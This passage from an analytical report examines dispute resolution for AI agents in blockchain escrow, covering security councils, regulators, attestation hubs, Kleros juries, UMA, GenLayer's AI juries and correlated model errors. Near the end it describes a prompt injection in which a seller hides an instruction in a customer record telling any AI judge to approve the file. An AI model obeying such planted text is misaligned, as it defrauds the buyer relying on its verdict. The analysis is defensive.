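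In the code, though, a fast freeze and a slow release are less different than they sound. The council froze the ether by transferring it, which required giving itself the power to impersonate any user. It could have used the same function to send the ether to one of its own members. The software would have allowed much more than a freeze, so restraint depended on the council's members.

Delays also depend on software that can fail. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026) reports a vulnerability in the timelock, the contract that makes approved decisions wait before they take effect. Decisions reach the timelock through a bridge between two networks, and a function in the timelock could have removed the bridge's right to submit them. The council repaired the flaw less than three days after the Arbitrum Foundation raised it, and said that no funds had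 been at risk. Without emergency powers, the repair would have had to go through the same process that the flaw threatened.

Narrow powers are a better safeguard for a small escrow. The dataset contract could give an outside authority a key that can only pause withdrawals for up to 14 days and send the money to either the buyer or the seller. A stranger who stole this key couldn't pay himself, although he could sell his help to one of the two firms. The restriction also limits an honest court. If the seller's stake came from stolen coins, the court couldn't send them directly to the theft victim. It would have to pay one of the firms and order that firm to pay her.

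Networks can't easily limit their councils in the same way, because nobody knows what the next emergency will require. Several people who replied to the KelpDAO notice therefore asked for written rules on when the council may act, who may request it and what it must disclose. Such rules would help a court or the token holders judge the council afterwards. But according to Greenfield, the council needs only nine of twelve signatures to act, so the rules wouldn't stop nine dishonest members.

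Public logs are also useful after the event. Anyone can look up the transactions that moved the KelpDAO ether, so the council could not have moved it secretly. But the explanation that accompanies a transaction is only as reliable as its author. The council's notice dates the freeze to 11:26 pm Eastern time on 21 April, but The Block had already reported it at 12:26 am that day, so it must have happened on the evening of the 20th. The blockchain's timestamps correct this trivial mistake, but nothing on the chain would correct a false account of who asked for the freeze or why. A ledger can make authority enforceable but not legitimate, as *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* puts it.

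### When two courts disagree

A keyholder can usually comply with two orders to freeze the same money. Orders conflict when one court requires a transfer and another forbids it, or when two courts require transfers to different people.

The Binance case could develop in that direction. Varghese reports in *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* that while the court was ordering companies to maintain their freezes, the US Justice Department had authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the funds that Tether and Circle had frozen. He reports no clash, and the two may want the same outcome. But suppose the Abu Dhabi court told Circle to return a sum to Binance, while an American court told it to hand the same sum to the government. Circle could obey both by creating new tokens, but it would then owe the dollars twice. A council that holds ether cannot create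 more of it, so it would have to disobey one of the courts.

The keyholder should usually leave the money where it is and ask one or both courts to change their orders. The KelpDAO dispute went roughly this way, although that conflict was between a court and a plan that token holders had backed, and a single judge could resolve it. In common-law countries, a holder who claims no share of the money can also ask a court to decide between the rival claimants, a procedure called interpleader. A foreign court doesn't have to accept that court's decision. It may consider that its own order would force the keyholder to break the law elsewhere, but it doesn't have to excuse the keyholder for that reason.

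If neither court gives way, the keyholder will probably obey the one that can penalise it more, usually the one in the country where it has its staff, licence and bank accounts. The money then goes to whoever sued there, who may not have the better claim.

Spreading the keys across several countries makes it harder for one state to seize control, but easier for one state to block a transfer. When a transfer needs nine signatures out of twelve, any four keyholders can prevent it. If four of them live in a country whose court forbids the transfer, the other eight cannot complete it, even if another country orders them to. This protects users from a government that wants to take their money, but it also lets that government stop a theft victim from recovering hers.

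A contract can include a rule for conflicting orders, such as holding the money until both authorities send the same instruction. But its programmer has to know in advance which authorities to recognise, and the victim of a theft by a stranger's agent had no chance to choose them. Holding the money is still safer than paying the first claimant who presents an order, because a court can later release frozen money but often cannot recover money that has been paid out. However, the rightful owner has to wait, and a rival with a weak claim can use the delay to press for a settlement.

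## What can regulators and expert bodies add?

A court usually learns about an agent's violation only after it has caused harm and somebody sues. A regulator can set conditions before the agent starts work and monitor it while it operates. An expert body can tell the forum what happened to the data, which a judge may not be able to work out alone.

### Licences, supervision and findings

Suppose a regulator required a licence for any agent that handles customer records. On-chain, the licence would be a credential, a signed attestation that the holder of a particular key may do this work until a stated date. The escrow contract in the dataset job could reject a seller's agent that lacked one. Registration only identifies the agent's owner. With a licence, the buyer would also know that somebody considered the agent fit for the work.

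The regulator needs a way to withdraw the licence. It can publish a list of revoked credentials, but this works only if the contract checks the list before every job. Alternatively, it can issue one-day licences and stop renewing a bad agent's. That agent could then keep working for up to 24 hours, and a fault in the regulator's computers could stop every honest agent from working the next day. The programmer also has to decide in advance whether the escrow contract refunds the $1,000 or lets the agent finish if the seller loses its licence halfway through a job.

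While the agent works, a regulator might want to read its records or stop it. Anyone can read a public blockchain, but the agent's instructions and logs are normally off-chain, so the regulator needs a key to them. *Blockchain Compliance* (Charoenwong, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that divide the power to decrypt among several guardians, who open a user's records together if somebody flags a transaction. Revoking the regulator's access protects only future records, because the regulator may have copied the old ones.

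A pause power would give the regulator a key that halts the escrow for a limited time. The difficulty is deciding who can cancel the key. A seller with that power would cancel the key as soon as the regulator used it. If only the regulator could cancel it, a thief who stole the key might use it to block its replacement. Letting a court replace the key would be safer.

After a dispute begins, a records specialist could sign a finding that 3,100 of the deleted rows belonged to customers who appear nowhere else in the file. The forum would still have to decide whether the instructions allowed those deletions. If the specialist later discovers a mistake, she can sign a new finding that replaces the first, but that helps little once the contract has paid. A contract that acts directly on findings should therefore wait a few days and check for a replacement before paying.

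### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

European law already requires a way to stop some smart contracts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the rules apply when a smart contract carries out a data-sharing agreement, and they cover vendors of applications that use such contracts and anyone whose activities involve deploying them for others. The rules require robust access controls, an archive of the transactions and code, a way to safely terminate or interrupt the contract, and consistency with the underlying agreement.

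Article 36 would probably cover a contract that releases a dataset to a buyer under such an agreement, but probably not an escrow that only holds the price of a cleaning job. The article also doesn't give a regulator control of the stop button, so the vendor can decide who controls it.

The European Commission wants to delete Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, but the article was still in force in late October 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the deletion in a June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). It agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament had yet to adopt its own position when The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* covered the decision. The AI part of the package went through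 separately on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. That part did not settle what happens to Article 36.

The Commission argues that there are no agreed standards for terms such as "robustness", that the required conformity assessment is unclear, and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains. The Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, also supports the deletion and calls the provision impracticable. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), by Brando Benifei, accepts that the legal uncertainty needs fixing but warns that deletion would remove minimum safeguards for security and control. Neither the committee nor Parliament had endorsed the draft.

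A programmer can include a pause function when writing a contract, as stablecoin issuers routinely do, so the Commission's point about public blockchains holds only for unchangeable contracts that are already running. The complaint about standards is stronger, because a small developer can't show that its contract is "robust" without knowing what the word requires, but a clearer definition would also solve that. If the deletion goes through, firms can still agree to use a contract with a pause function, though each buyer's agent will have to check for one.

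### Which rules to put into code

Charoenwong and colleagues propose automating well-defined, stable rules and leaving judgments that depend on context to officials. The group includes researchers at the University of Utah and the business school INSEAD, and one author from ChainArgos, a blockchain analytics company.

Part of the case for regulators and expert bodies is technical. A program can check that a seller holds a valid licence but not that the seller took reasonable care, so a coded version of the reasonable-care rule will be unreliable.

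The choice between code and officials also depends on cost. Code is expensive to write and audit but cheap to run, while an official costs money every time. Suppose it costs $200,000 to code a rule and $5 for a person to check one job. Ignoring the small running cost, the code breaks even after 40,000 jobs. If the regulator rewrites the rule every 10,000 jobs and the programmers have to start again each time, those 40,000 jobs cost $800,000 with code and $200,000 with people. So a rule's stability matters as much as its precision in deciding whether to code it, and rules about AI agents are unlikely to be stable for some years.

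The paper ranks costs only as low, moderate or high, and reports no measurements. Its examples are also weak. It cites Singapore's Project Ubin as a case of regulators watching a blockchain directly and stepping in only when risk crosses a threshold, but Ubin was mainly a trial of payments and settlement between banks. Agents can also evade a threshold. If a regulator looks only at jobs above $10,000, an agent can avoid review by splitting a $50,000 job into six smaller ones.

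Charoenwong and colleagues say that having algorithms monitor transactions and people enforce the rules afterwards is "essentially the worst of both worlds" on cost. Somebody has to pay for both the technology and the staff, and a failure can be blamed on either. Much of the dataset job works this way, since the blockchain records the delivery and people argue about it later. The researchers' reasoning favours doing as much as possible before the money moves, such as checking the licence and the spending limit, so that officials see fewer cases.

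Automatic enforcement also raises a fairness question. Teachers in Texas couldn't check the algorithmic scores their school district used in employment decisions, and in 2017 a federal court there sided with them on due process. An agent's owner could make a similar complaint if a government licence system blocked the agent without a reason or an appeal. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes a system that can restrict an agent's future tasks because a model predicts that it will misbehave. The owner's complaint would be stronger in that case, because there would be no past act to explain or deny.

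### Evidence before a risky action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes regulating AI agents the way institutions already regulate doctors. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration. Similarly, an AI agent could plan freely, but it would be unable to carry out a designated high-risk action until separate authorities had attested to the facts that the action depends on.

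The agent first tells a program called a hub what it intends to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for that one action and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent collects the evidence from the authorities' own systems, each of which signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent carries these answers but can't forge them or reuse them for another action. The hub then checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule, and either performs the action or issues a narrow permit, but it refuses if anything is missing.

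In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, before an agent can put new code into service, the hub requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two reviewers approved it with no comments left unresolved, and that a security scan found no serious vulnerabilities. The single-use permit in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* works similarly, but it checks a payment against the owner's own rules, whereas the hub relies on outside parties for facts about the world.

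This could have prevented most of the harm in the dataset job. Suppose the buyer's system treated any deletion of more than a hundred customer records as high-risk. The seller's agent would then have needed a statement from a backup service that a copy existed, and another from a separate matching program that every deleted row had a surviving duplicate. The matching program might have made the same mistake as the agent, but the buyer could have restored the records from the backup, perhaps before its own clients lost $40,000.

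The design keeps a log in which a hash links each entry to the one before, and it does not need a blockchain. Whoever runs the hub could still alter an entry and rebuild the log from there, and outsiders would notice only if they had kept earlier copies. Posting the latest hash to a public blockchain every hour would make such a rewrite easy to detect.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can't check whether the declared action is what the human principal wanted, or whether an agent has broken a harmful plan into steps that each look legitimate. Facts can also change after an authority signs. If a licensing body signs an attestation at noon with a five-minute expiry and revokes the licence at 12:01, the agent can still act on the old attestation for four minutes. A shorter expiry reduces the gap but makes the agent request attestations more often, and collecting several is already too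 slow and costly for routine work.

His prescription example has a weakness that he doesn't mention. The service that checks for drug interactions also reports whether the drug is a controlled substance. Only if it is does the rule require another authority to confirm that the doctor may prescribe that class of drug, so if the service wrongly reported that the drug wasn't controlled, the second check would be skipped. Requiring several attestations gives less protection when one of them determines whether another is needed. So far the support for the method consists of these worked examples and a proof-of-concept program, which shows that the method can be built but not how it performs against a determined attacker.

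### False certificates and paid auditors

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". A claim about which permissions an agent holds can meet this definition if the counterparty can inspect the permissions itself. The definition is too optimistic for a claim that an auditor examined the agent and found it careful, because the counterparty still has to take that claim on trust.

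An auditor may want to please the seller who pays the bill. A seller can also shop around among honest auditors. Suppose each of ten honest auditors has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. A seller that tries all ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean report, and a registry that shows only successful audits will make the flawed agent look sound. A blockchain could help by recording the start of every audit. Buyers could then see the failed and abandoned audits alongside any successful ones, provided they refused certificates without a recorded start.

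Changing who pays the auditor also helps. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, their experiment, published in 2013, assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories polluted less. An escrow contract could copy much of this by charging a small fee on every job, drawing an auditor at random from an approved list and paying the auditor from the pooled fees. But the rechecks need people, and a software audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

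Somebody also has to decide who belongs on the approved list. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 concern outside AI auditors and verifiers. None of these bills requires a blockchain, but they could produce auditors whose signatures a court or an escrow contract would have some reason to accept.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer would have had a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. The attorney general could have revoked a body's designation if it lost its independence from the AI industry. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before conducting audits under state law, and would have let the public report misconduct. Legislators often rewrite such bills heavily.

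A legal defence gives developers a good reason to seek certification, but it also makes a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If certifiers compete for business, the strictest may lose its customers. A single public body would avoid that competition, but it would become the only target for lobbying, bribes and hackers. Charoenwong and colleagues similarly argue that private certifiers could become chokepoints or abuse their position.

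Industry can also capture regulators more subtly, through their need for expertise. Charoenwong and colleagues say that financial regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate cryptographic systems. Regulators will probably have to hire people from the companies that build these systems, or ask those companies what the standards should be. This is hard to avoid in a new field. Regulators could require experts to disclose their clients and bar them from judging any company they worked for in the past year. That would help with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't remove the bias that arises if most experts share the industry's assumptions.

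### A regulator's reach

A strict local licence can drive business elsewhere. Since 2015, New York's BitLicense has required virtual currency companies to hold capital, monitor transactions and maintain cybersecurity programs. Charoenwong and colleagues report that the cost of complying led companies to leave the state. An agent's owner could move even more easily, since the agent can work from any server.

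A smart contract that has to satisfy regulators in many countries is hard to change. If regulators in five countries must each approve a change to its code, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the change has only a 59% chance of passing. Adding a sixth country's rules means asking the first five again. Some rules also conflict outright, for instance if one country requires the contract to seize funds in circumstances where another treats seizure as a violation of property rights. It therefore seems better to keep national rules out of the escrow and let each buyer's agent check for the licences its own country requires.

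Some code runs without anyone a regulator could order to change it, though its developers can still be prosecuted. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and its smart contracts. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned or could alter those contracts, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

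### Permanent records and the right to erasure

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data and, in many cases, to erase data it no longer needs. Blockchains are designed to prevent records from being changed or erased. The GDPR covers data about people, not companies, so a large firm's wallet address raises few problems. But the dataset contains customers' data, and the seller might be one person working from home, whose wallet address could also be personal data.

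The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It advised organisations not to store personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles, and said that technical impossibility does not excuse ignoring people's rights. It is safer to keep the data off-chain and store on the blockchain only a record that becomes meaningless once the original data is deleted.

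A plain hash may not keep personal data secret. If the blockchain holds the hash of somebody's birth date, anyone can hash all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and to keep that number secret. Once the holder deletes both the data and the number, nobody can learn anything useful from the remaining hash.

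That deletion also destroys evidence. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs for a legal claim, so the buyer could keep the disputed records while the case was running, but might have to erase them afterwards. Anyone who later doubted the specialist's finding could see that a file had existed, but couldn't check the finding against it. Salfeld-Nebgen's log has the same problem, because it keeps the signed attestations so that third parties can verify each decision later. In the prescription example, those attestations include facts about a patient's medicines. A European hospital would need to store them separately and put only protected hashes in the log. After an erasure, nobody could fully verify the affected decision.

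Mistaken findings are also awkward to correct. Suppose an expert body wrongly finds that the home worker's agent committed fraud. The body can add a later entry that withdraws the finding, and well-written contracts will read only the latest status. But people can still see the accusation, and other programs may have acted on it. The body could limit the damage by publishing only a reference number and a status such as "under review", and keeping the reasons on its own server, where it can change or delete them.

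The Digital Omnibus may alter how much of this counts as personal data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the current definition but clarify that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that cannot realistically identify the person. A cryptocurrency exchange that knows its customers would still have to treat their wallet addresses as personal data, while a validator that sees only the addresses might not. The privacy group noyb is more pessimistic about the proposal and expects user IDs and similar pseudonyms to regularly fall outside the GDPR, The Paypers reports.

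Parliament may change the text again. Even under the Council's version, the answer for a public blockchain would depend on who reads it, and the person who writes an entry can't know who will read it in ten years or what else those readers will know.

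## Can token-holder juries or AI judges make the first decision?

A specialist arbitrator could easily cost more than the $1,000 in dispute over the dataset, so some designs give the first decision to a cheaper forum and keep human institutions for appeals. That forum can be either a jury of strangers who hold a project's tokens or a panel of AI models. Both rely on several voters judging independently, and each can lose that independence in its own ways.

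### How Kleros chooses and pays jurors

Kleros, whose jurors decided the Mexican lease dispute, takes its name from the Greek word for drawing lots. Chaffer and colleagues trace the idea to ancient Athens, where a device picked jurors at random from the citizens who came to court on the day of a trial. Kleros draws its jurors from people who have staked its token. The more tokens a person stakes, the better their chance of a seat, and someone who stakes many can get several seats on one jury.

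In the dataset job, the escrow contract would freeze the $1,000 and send the dispute to Kleros. Perhaps three jurors would read the instructions and the evidence, then vote on whether to refund the buyer or pay the seller. Jurors who vote with the majority share the parties' fee and the stakes that minority voters lose, according to Wolters Kluwer's *What can mediators learn from Kleros*. Kleros uses agreement as a substitute for accuracy because it has no known correct answer to check the votes against.

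If every account had the same chance of a seat, someone could open a thousand accounts, as people did on Moltbook, to improve their odds. Kleros prevents this by weighting the draw by stake, so a thousand accounts that share 100 tokens have the same combined chance as one account with all 100.

The rule also favours large token holders. A person who owns 30% of the staked tokens has a 21.6% chance of controlling a jury of three, but only a 5.0% chance of controlling a jury of 15. For a person who owns 60%, the chance rises from 64.8% with three jurors to 78.7% with 15. A larger jury therefore protects the parties only if no person or colluding group owns half or more of the stake.

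A party who loses can appeal to a larger jury. Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, says on its page about Kleros 2.0 that a jury of *n* is followed by one of 2*n* + 1, so three jurors lead to seven, then 15, then 31. At $20 per juror, those four rounds would cost $1,120, more than the price of the job. A forum post, *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, describes the same problem in a $500 web development dispute, where five jurors at $20 each would use up a fifth of the money.

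### Voting for the expected answer

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) gives the example of two people who will receive $1,000 if they meet in New York tomorrow without arranging a time or place. Many people would go to Times Square at noon. Schelling called an answer like this a focal point. It works because each person expects the other to choose it.

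Kleros relies on the truth being the focal point. Each juror votes honestly because she expects the others to. This is plausible for simple questions, such as whether the seller delivered a file by Friday. On a harder question, the reward goes to whoever best predicts the other jurors, and Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros* argues that they may converge on the simplest answer, which may not be the just one. In the dataset job, the simplest answer is that records are missing, so the buyer should get a refund. A juror who reads the instructions closely may conclude that the seller followed them. But if she doubts that the other two will read as closely, she earns more by voting for the refund.

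In a reply that the Cyberjustice Laboratory also published, Kleros said that its jurors weigh evidence under applicable norms, much as judges do, so they should be able to recognise the fairer option. This answers part of the objection, because a norm such as "unclear instructions count against whoever wrote them" gives all three jurors the same reason to favour the seller. Kleros can publish norms like this for each type of dispute, but the jurors still have to do the work of applying them to the file.

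*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal for Kleros, assumes that reviewing a case takes real effort and that honest jurors will sometimes disagree with an honest majority. A juror may therefore do little work and still be paid most of the time. Suppose buyers win 70% of data-cleaning disputes, and a juror gains $20 for matching the majority and loses $20 otherwise. A juror who always votes for the buyer without opening the file earns $8 per case on average. One who spends an hour on the evidence and matches the majority 85% of the time earns $14, only $6 more for the hour of work.

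Vague terms make the jurors' task harder still. Chaffer and colleagues describe an early Kleros trial in which users submitted pictures of dogs to a list, and anyone could challenge a picture by putting down a deposit. A user called Ricky got a picture of a white cat in snow, taken at an angle, onto the list. He then claimed a bounty that Kleros had offered for pictures that "clearly show" a cat. Somebody would probably have challenged a clearer picture of a cat, so meeting the bounty's condition made it harder to get onto the list.

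Chaffer and colleagues nevertheless present Kleros as a pattern for settling disputes at machine speed. Automatically freezing and paying out money would suit that purpose, but Kleros relies on human jurors, who need time to read.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to exploit voters who are paid for agreeing with one another. Buterin credits the attack to Andrew Miller. *P* is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is any small extra amount.

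Suppose *P* is $20 and the seller in the dataset job knows that the file is bad. The seller promises $21 to every juror who votes to pay the seller, but only if the majority votes to refund the buyer. A juror would then face these payoffs:

| Is there a bribe? | What the other jurors do | She votes for a refund | She votes to pay the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Refund the buyer | $20 | $0 |
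| No | Pay the seller | $0 | $20 |
| Yes | Refund the buyer | $20 | $21 |
| Yes | Pay the seller | $0 | $20 |

Without the bribe, her best vote depends on how she expects the others to vote, but with it she earns more by voting to pay the seller, whatever they do. If every juror reasons this way, the majority votes to pay the seller, so the condition for the bribe is not met and the seller owes the jurors nothing. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* uses a similar table to explain the attack.

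The table applies only when her vote doesn't decide the case. If the others split evenly, she is in the majority either way and earns $20. The table also leaves out her stake. If minority voters lose $50, the seller has to promise $71 instead of $21. But a minority on a jury of five has at most two members, so the seller needs only $142 in reserve to try to keep the $1,000.

The jurors don't have to trust the seller's promise, since a smart contract can hold the $142 and pay out according to the recorded votes. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) implemented such contracts as markets for bribing Ethereum's validators. One buys votes for a competing version of the chain, and another pays validators to leave the network. The paper calculates an optimal payment of 9.23 ether, about $34,000 at the time, for each validator that leaves. This work suggests that writing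 the contract would be the easy part of bribing a Kleros jury, though it isn't evidence that anyone has bribed one.

Keeping votes secret until everyone has voted stops jurors from copying one another, but it doesn't stop the bribe if the votes become public afterwards, because the seller's contract can read them. A system that never reveals individual votes would make the bribe harder to pay, but it would have to reward and penalise jurors without showing how each one voted.

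The buyer could respond with the opposite offer, promising $21 to jurors who vote for a refund if the majority votes to pay the seller. In the simple version without stakes, each juror would then earn $1 more by being in the minority, and nobody could predict the verdict. Either side could raise its offer, which favors the party with more money.

Appeals are a better defence. According to Kleros, its appeal system gives jurors a reason to agree with how later juries would decide, including jurors who have not yet been drawn. The seller's bribe must also look convincing for those later rounds. For a jury of 31, the reserve would have to cover 15 jurors at $71 each, or $1,065, which is more than the seller could gain from this job. However, the buyer must be able to afford the appeals, and a seller with many disputes could spread the cost of building the bribery contract across them.

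### UMA and the Ukrainian minerals market

UMA, another blockchain system for answering questions about the outside world, puts an answer to a vote only if someone disputes it. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond. If nobody objects during the challenge window, the contract treats the answer as correct, which is why engineers call this an optimistic oracle. Anyone who objects must also put up a bond, and an unresolved dispute goes to UMA's token holders. They vote with all the tokens they have staked, and those who vote against the majority lose a small part of their stake. The side that wins the dispute gets its bond back and part of the loser's.

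For the dataset job, the seller's agent would assert that the file met the terms. If the buyer's agent did not object, the escrow would pay without involving jurors. This keeps costs low when most deals go well. The system still depends on how jurors would vote, because the threat of a dispute would not deter false claims if jurors were likely to approve them.

Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, uses UMA to settle many of its markets. In March 2025 UMA's voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April, although the two governments didn't sign one until 30 April. People had traded about $7 million on the question. The Block and other outlets reported that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of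 the question, but refused to refund the losers because it did not consider this a market failure.

The large holder could not have won with a quarter of the vote alone. Ukraine had accepted draft terms in February, and some voters may honestly have thought this was enough. But a known block of votes affects how everyone else expects the vote to go. A holder with 25% reaches half the vote once a third of the remaining voters agree, and the penalty for being in the minority gives them a reason to agree. The block can therefore influence votes much as a bribe would, without anyone offering one.

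Critics accused the large holder of trying to profit from a bet on yes. Whether or not that was true, a voter can have a financial stake in the answer, which would normally disqualify a judge. Kleros's random draw offers some protection, because a large holder can't be certain of getting onto a particular jury.

### GenLayer's Internet Court

Internet Court uses language models as jurors. The GenLayer Foundation launched it as an open standard on 10 July 2026, with a consortium of 27 companies, according to The Sociable (2026). The article discloses a commercial link to one of the businesses it covers. The standard combines existing protocols, including ERC-8004 for identity, ERC-8183 for jobs and x402 for payments. GenLayer, Kleros and UMA handle verification and disputes.

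Heurist (2026), which lists tools for AI agents, described a version running on a test network in March. Two agents record a statement that either may later dispute, along with guidelines for judging it and a definition of acceptable evidence. If they agree on the outcome, the contract settles immediately. Otherwise, they submit their evidence, and an AI jury decides for party A or party B, or returns "undetermined".

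The jury for each case starts with five validators, computers that each run a language model. According to GenLayer, one validator, the leader, proposes a result. The others run the case themselves and submit encrypted votes, so they can't copy one another. The network then reveals the votes and accepts the result if a majority agrees.

Language models rarely give word-for-word identical answers, so the contract's developer decides what counts as agreement. The developer can require identical outputs, have another language model compare the answers against written criteria, or write a custom test. In the dataset job, a test that compared only the verdicts would treat two validators as agreeing even if they favoured the seller for contradictory reasons. A stricter test might never produce a majority. Whoever writes the template for such contracts therefore has some influence on thousands of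 later cases.

Anyone can appeal by putting up a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader proposes a fresh result, and the new and original validators vote on it together. The number of validators doubles with each further appeal until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant gets a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose the bond. Once the result is final, GenLayer cannot reverse it.

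In Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, Albert Castellana, the chief executive of GenLayer Labs, says the company offers an alternative when hiring a lawyer over a $10,000 dispute isn't worthwhile, and isn't trying to compete with the justice system. He says a resolution might cost a few cents, and the article says the AI jury reaches a verdict within minutes. These are the company's claims, and no independent test supports them. The Sociable's article cites a forecast that agents could mediate up to $5 trillion of consumer commerce by 2030, but it doesn't say how many disputes Internet Court has decided. Collective Memory, a social platform that rewards people for photos and videos, currently uses GenLayer to assess disputed images.

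The court also probably had no live network when it launched. GenLayer's *Networks*, updated on 11 June 2026, lists two test networks and two development environments but no main network. The test networks run real language models, so they can show whether the software works and how long a verdict takes. But their currency is free, so losing a bond costs nothing, and they can't show how well the court would resist people who could make real money by lying, offering bribes or filing groundless appeals.

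### How much do extra judges help?

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right answer. Suppose each juror is right 80% of the time. A jury of five gets the right answer when three, four or five of them are right:

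10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

Now suppose that in 30% of cases all the jurors share one judgement, perhaps because their models learned the same mistaken rule, while in the other 70% they judge independently. In the shared cases, five jurors are no more accurate than one, at 80%. The jury's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 94.2% + 0.3 × 80%, or 89.9%.

| Number of jurors | All cases independent | 30% of cases shared |
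|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.9% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 93.2% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 94% |

Adding jurors can't raise accuracy above 94%, because in 6% of all cases every juror makes the same mistake. With five jurors, these cases account for about three-fifths of all wrong verdicts. An appeal to a larger panel of similar models won't correct any of them.

The 30% figure is only an example, but there is evidence that language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard dataset, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on a question with four options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, but larger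 and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their providers and architectures differed.

That study covers older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't give an error rate for judging contracts in late 2026. It still weakens the case for the usual remedy of choosing models from different providers, which AgentCity also recommends. Using different providers probably helps, but a panel can be less independent than it appears from the number of providers. A better test of independence would give the same few hundred disputes to every model and to human experts, then count how often the models made the same mistake.

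Condorcet's theorem also implies that adding jurors makes a majority verdict less accurate when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If independent jurors are each right only 40% of the time on some type of question, a panel of five reaches the right verdict 31.7% of the time, and a panel of eleven about 25% of the time. This could happen with the dataset if models tended to assume that similar names at one address belong to the same person.

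If its errors are random, a panel that is right 89.9% of the time may still be worth using for a $1,000 job. About one verdict in ten would be wrong, so an average of about $100 per dispute would go to the wrong party, which is probably much less than an arbitrator's fee. But a dishonest seller could look for the kinds of bad work that every model approves and deliver only those. The seller would then win almost every dispute, even though the panel's average accuracy remained high.

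### AI judges as oracles

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a similar role for AI judges inside a controlled market for agents. An AI judge would check the output against the contract's constraints and return a pass or a fail that the contract could act on. A fail would block the payment and bring in further oversight.

They also suggest that agents put up a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the contract would automatically give the bond to the harmed party or an insurance pool. This requires much more judgment from the AI than checking a file against its specification. To find negligence in the dataset job, it would have to decide how carefully a reasonable data cleaner works.

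Tomašev and colleagues say that AI judges need robust protection against manipulation, and that independent bodies should provide these judges and strictly assess their performance. In the dataset job, the seller could hide a sentence in one of the customer records telling any AI that reads the file to approve it. A human juror would probably find this suspicious, but a model might follow the instruction. If the same sentence worked on several models, an appeal to other AI judges could fail for the same reason. The judge's software should separate evidence from instructions as far as possible, although no known method does this reliably.

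Gensyn, which runs a network for AI computation, takes a different approach to making AI judges trustworthy. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, the project's own disclosure, Gensyn's software makes a model produce exactly the same output on any supported hardware. Each decision comes with a receipt that anyone can use to rerun it. Gensyn (2026) announced in April that it would use AI models to settle bets on Delphi, its information market.

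Like a zero-knowledge proof, a rerun can confirm that the stated model gave the answer, but not that the answer was right. If sellers can run the judge before delivering a file, honest firms could predict the verdict and settle early, but dishonest ones could keep adjusting the file until it passes. Choosing the model at random after delivery would make this kind of adjustment harder, and the choice could still be recorded publicly so that others could check it.

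### When does the verdict bind outside the chain?

The escrow contract will carry out a verdict from a jury or an AI panel because the two firms set it up that way. To collect the $40,000 abroad, the buyer would still want an arbitral award that courts will enforce under the New York Convention.

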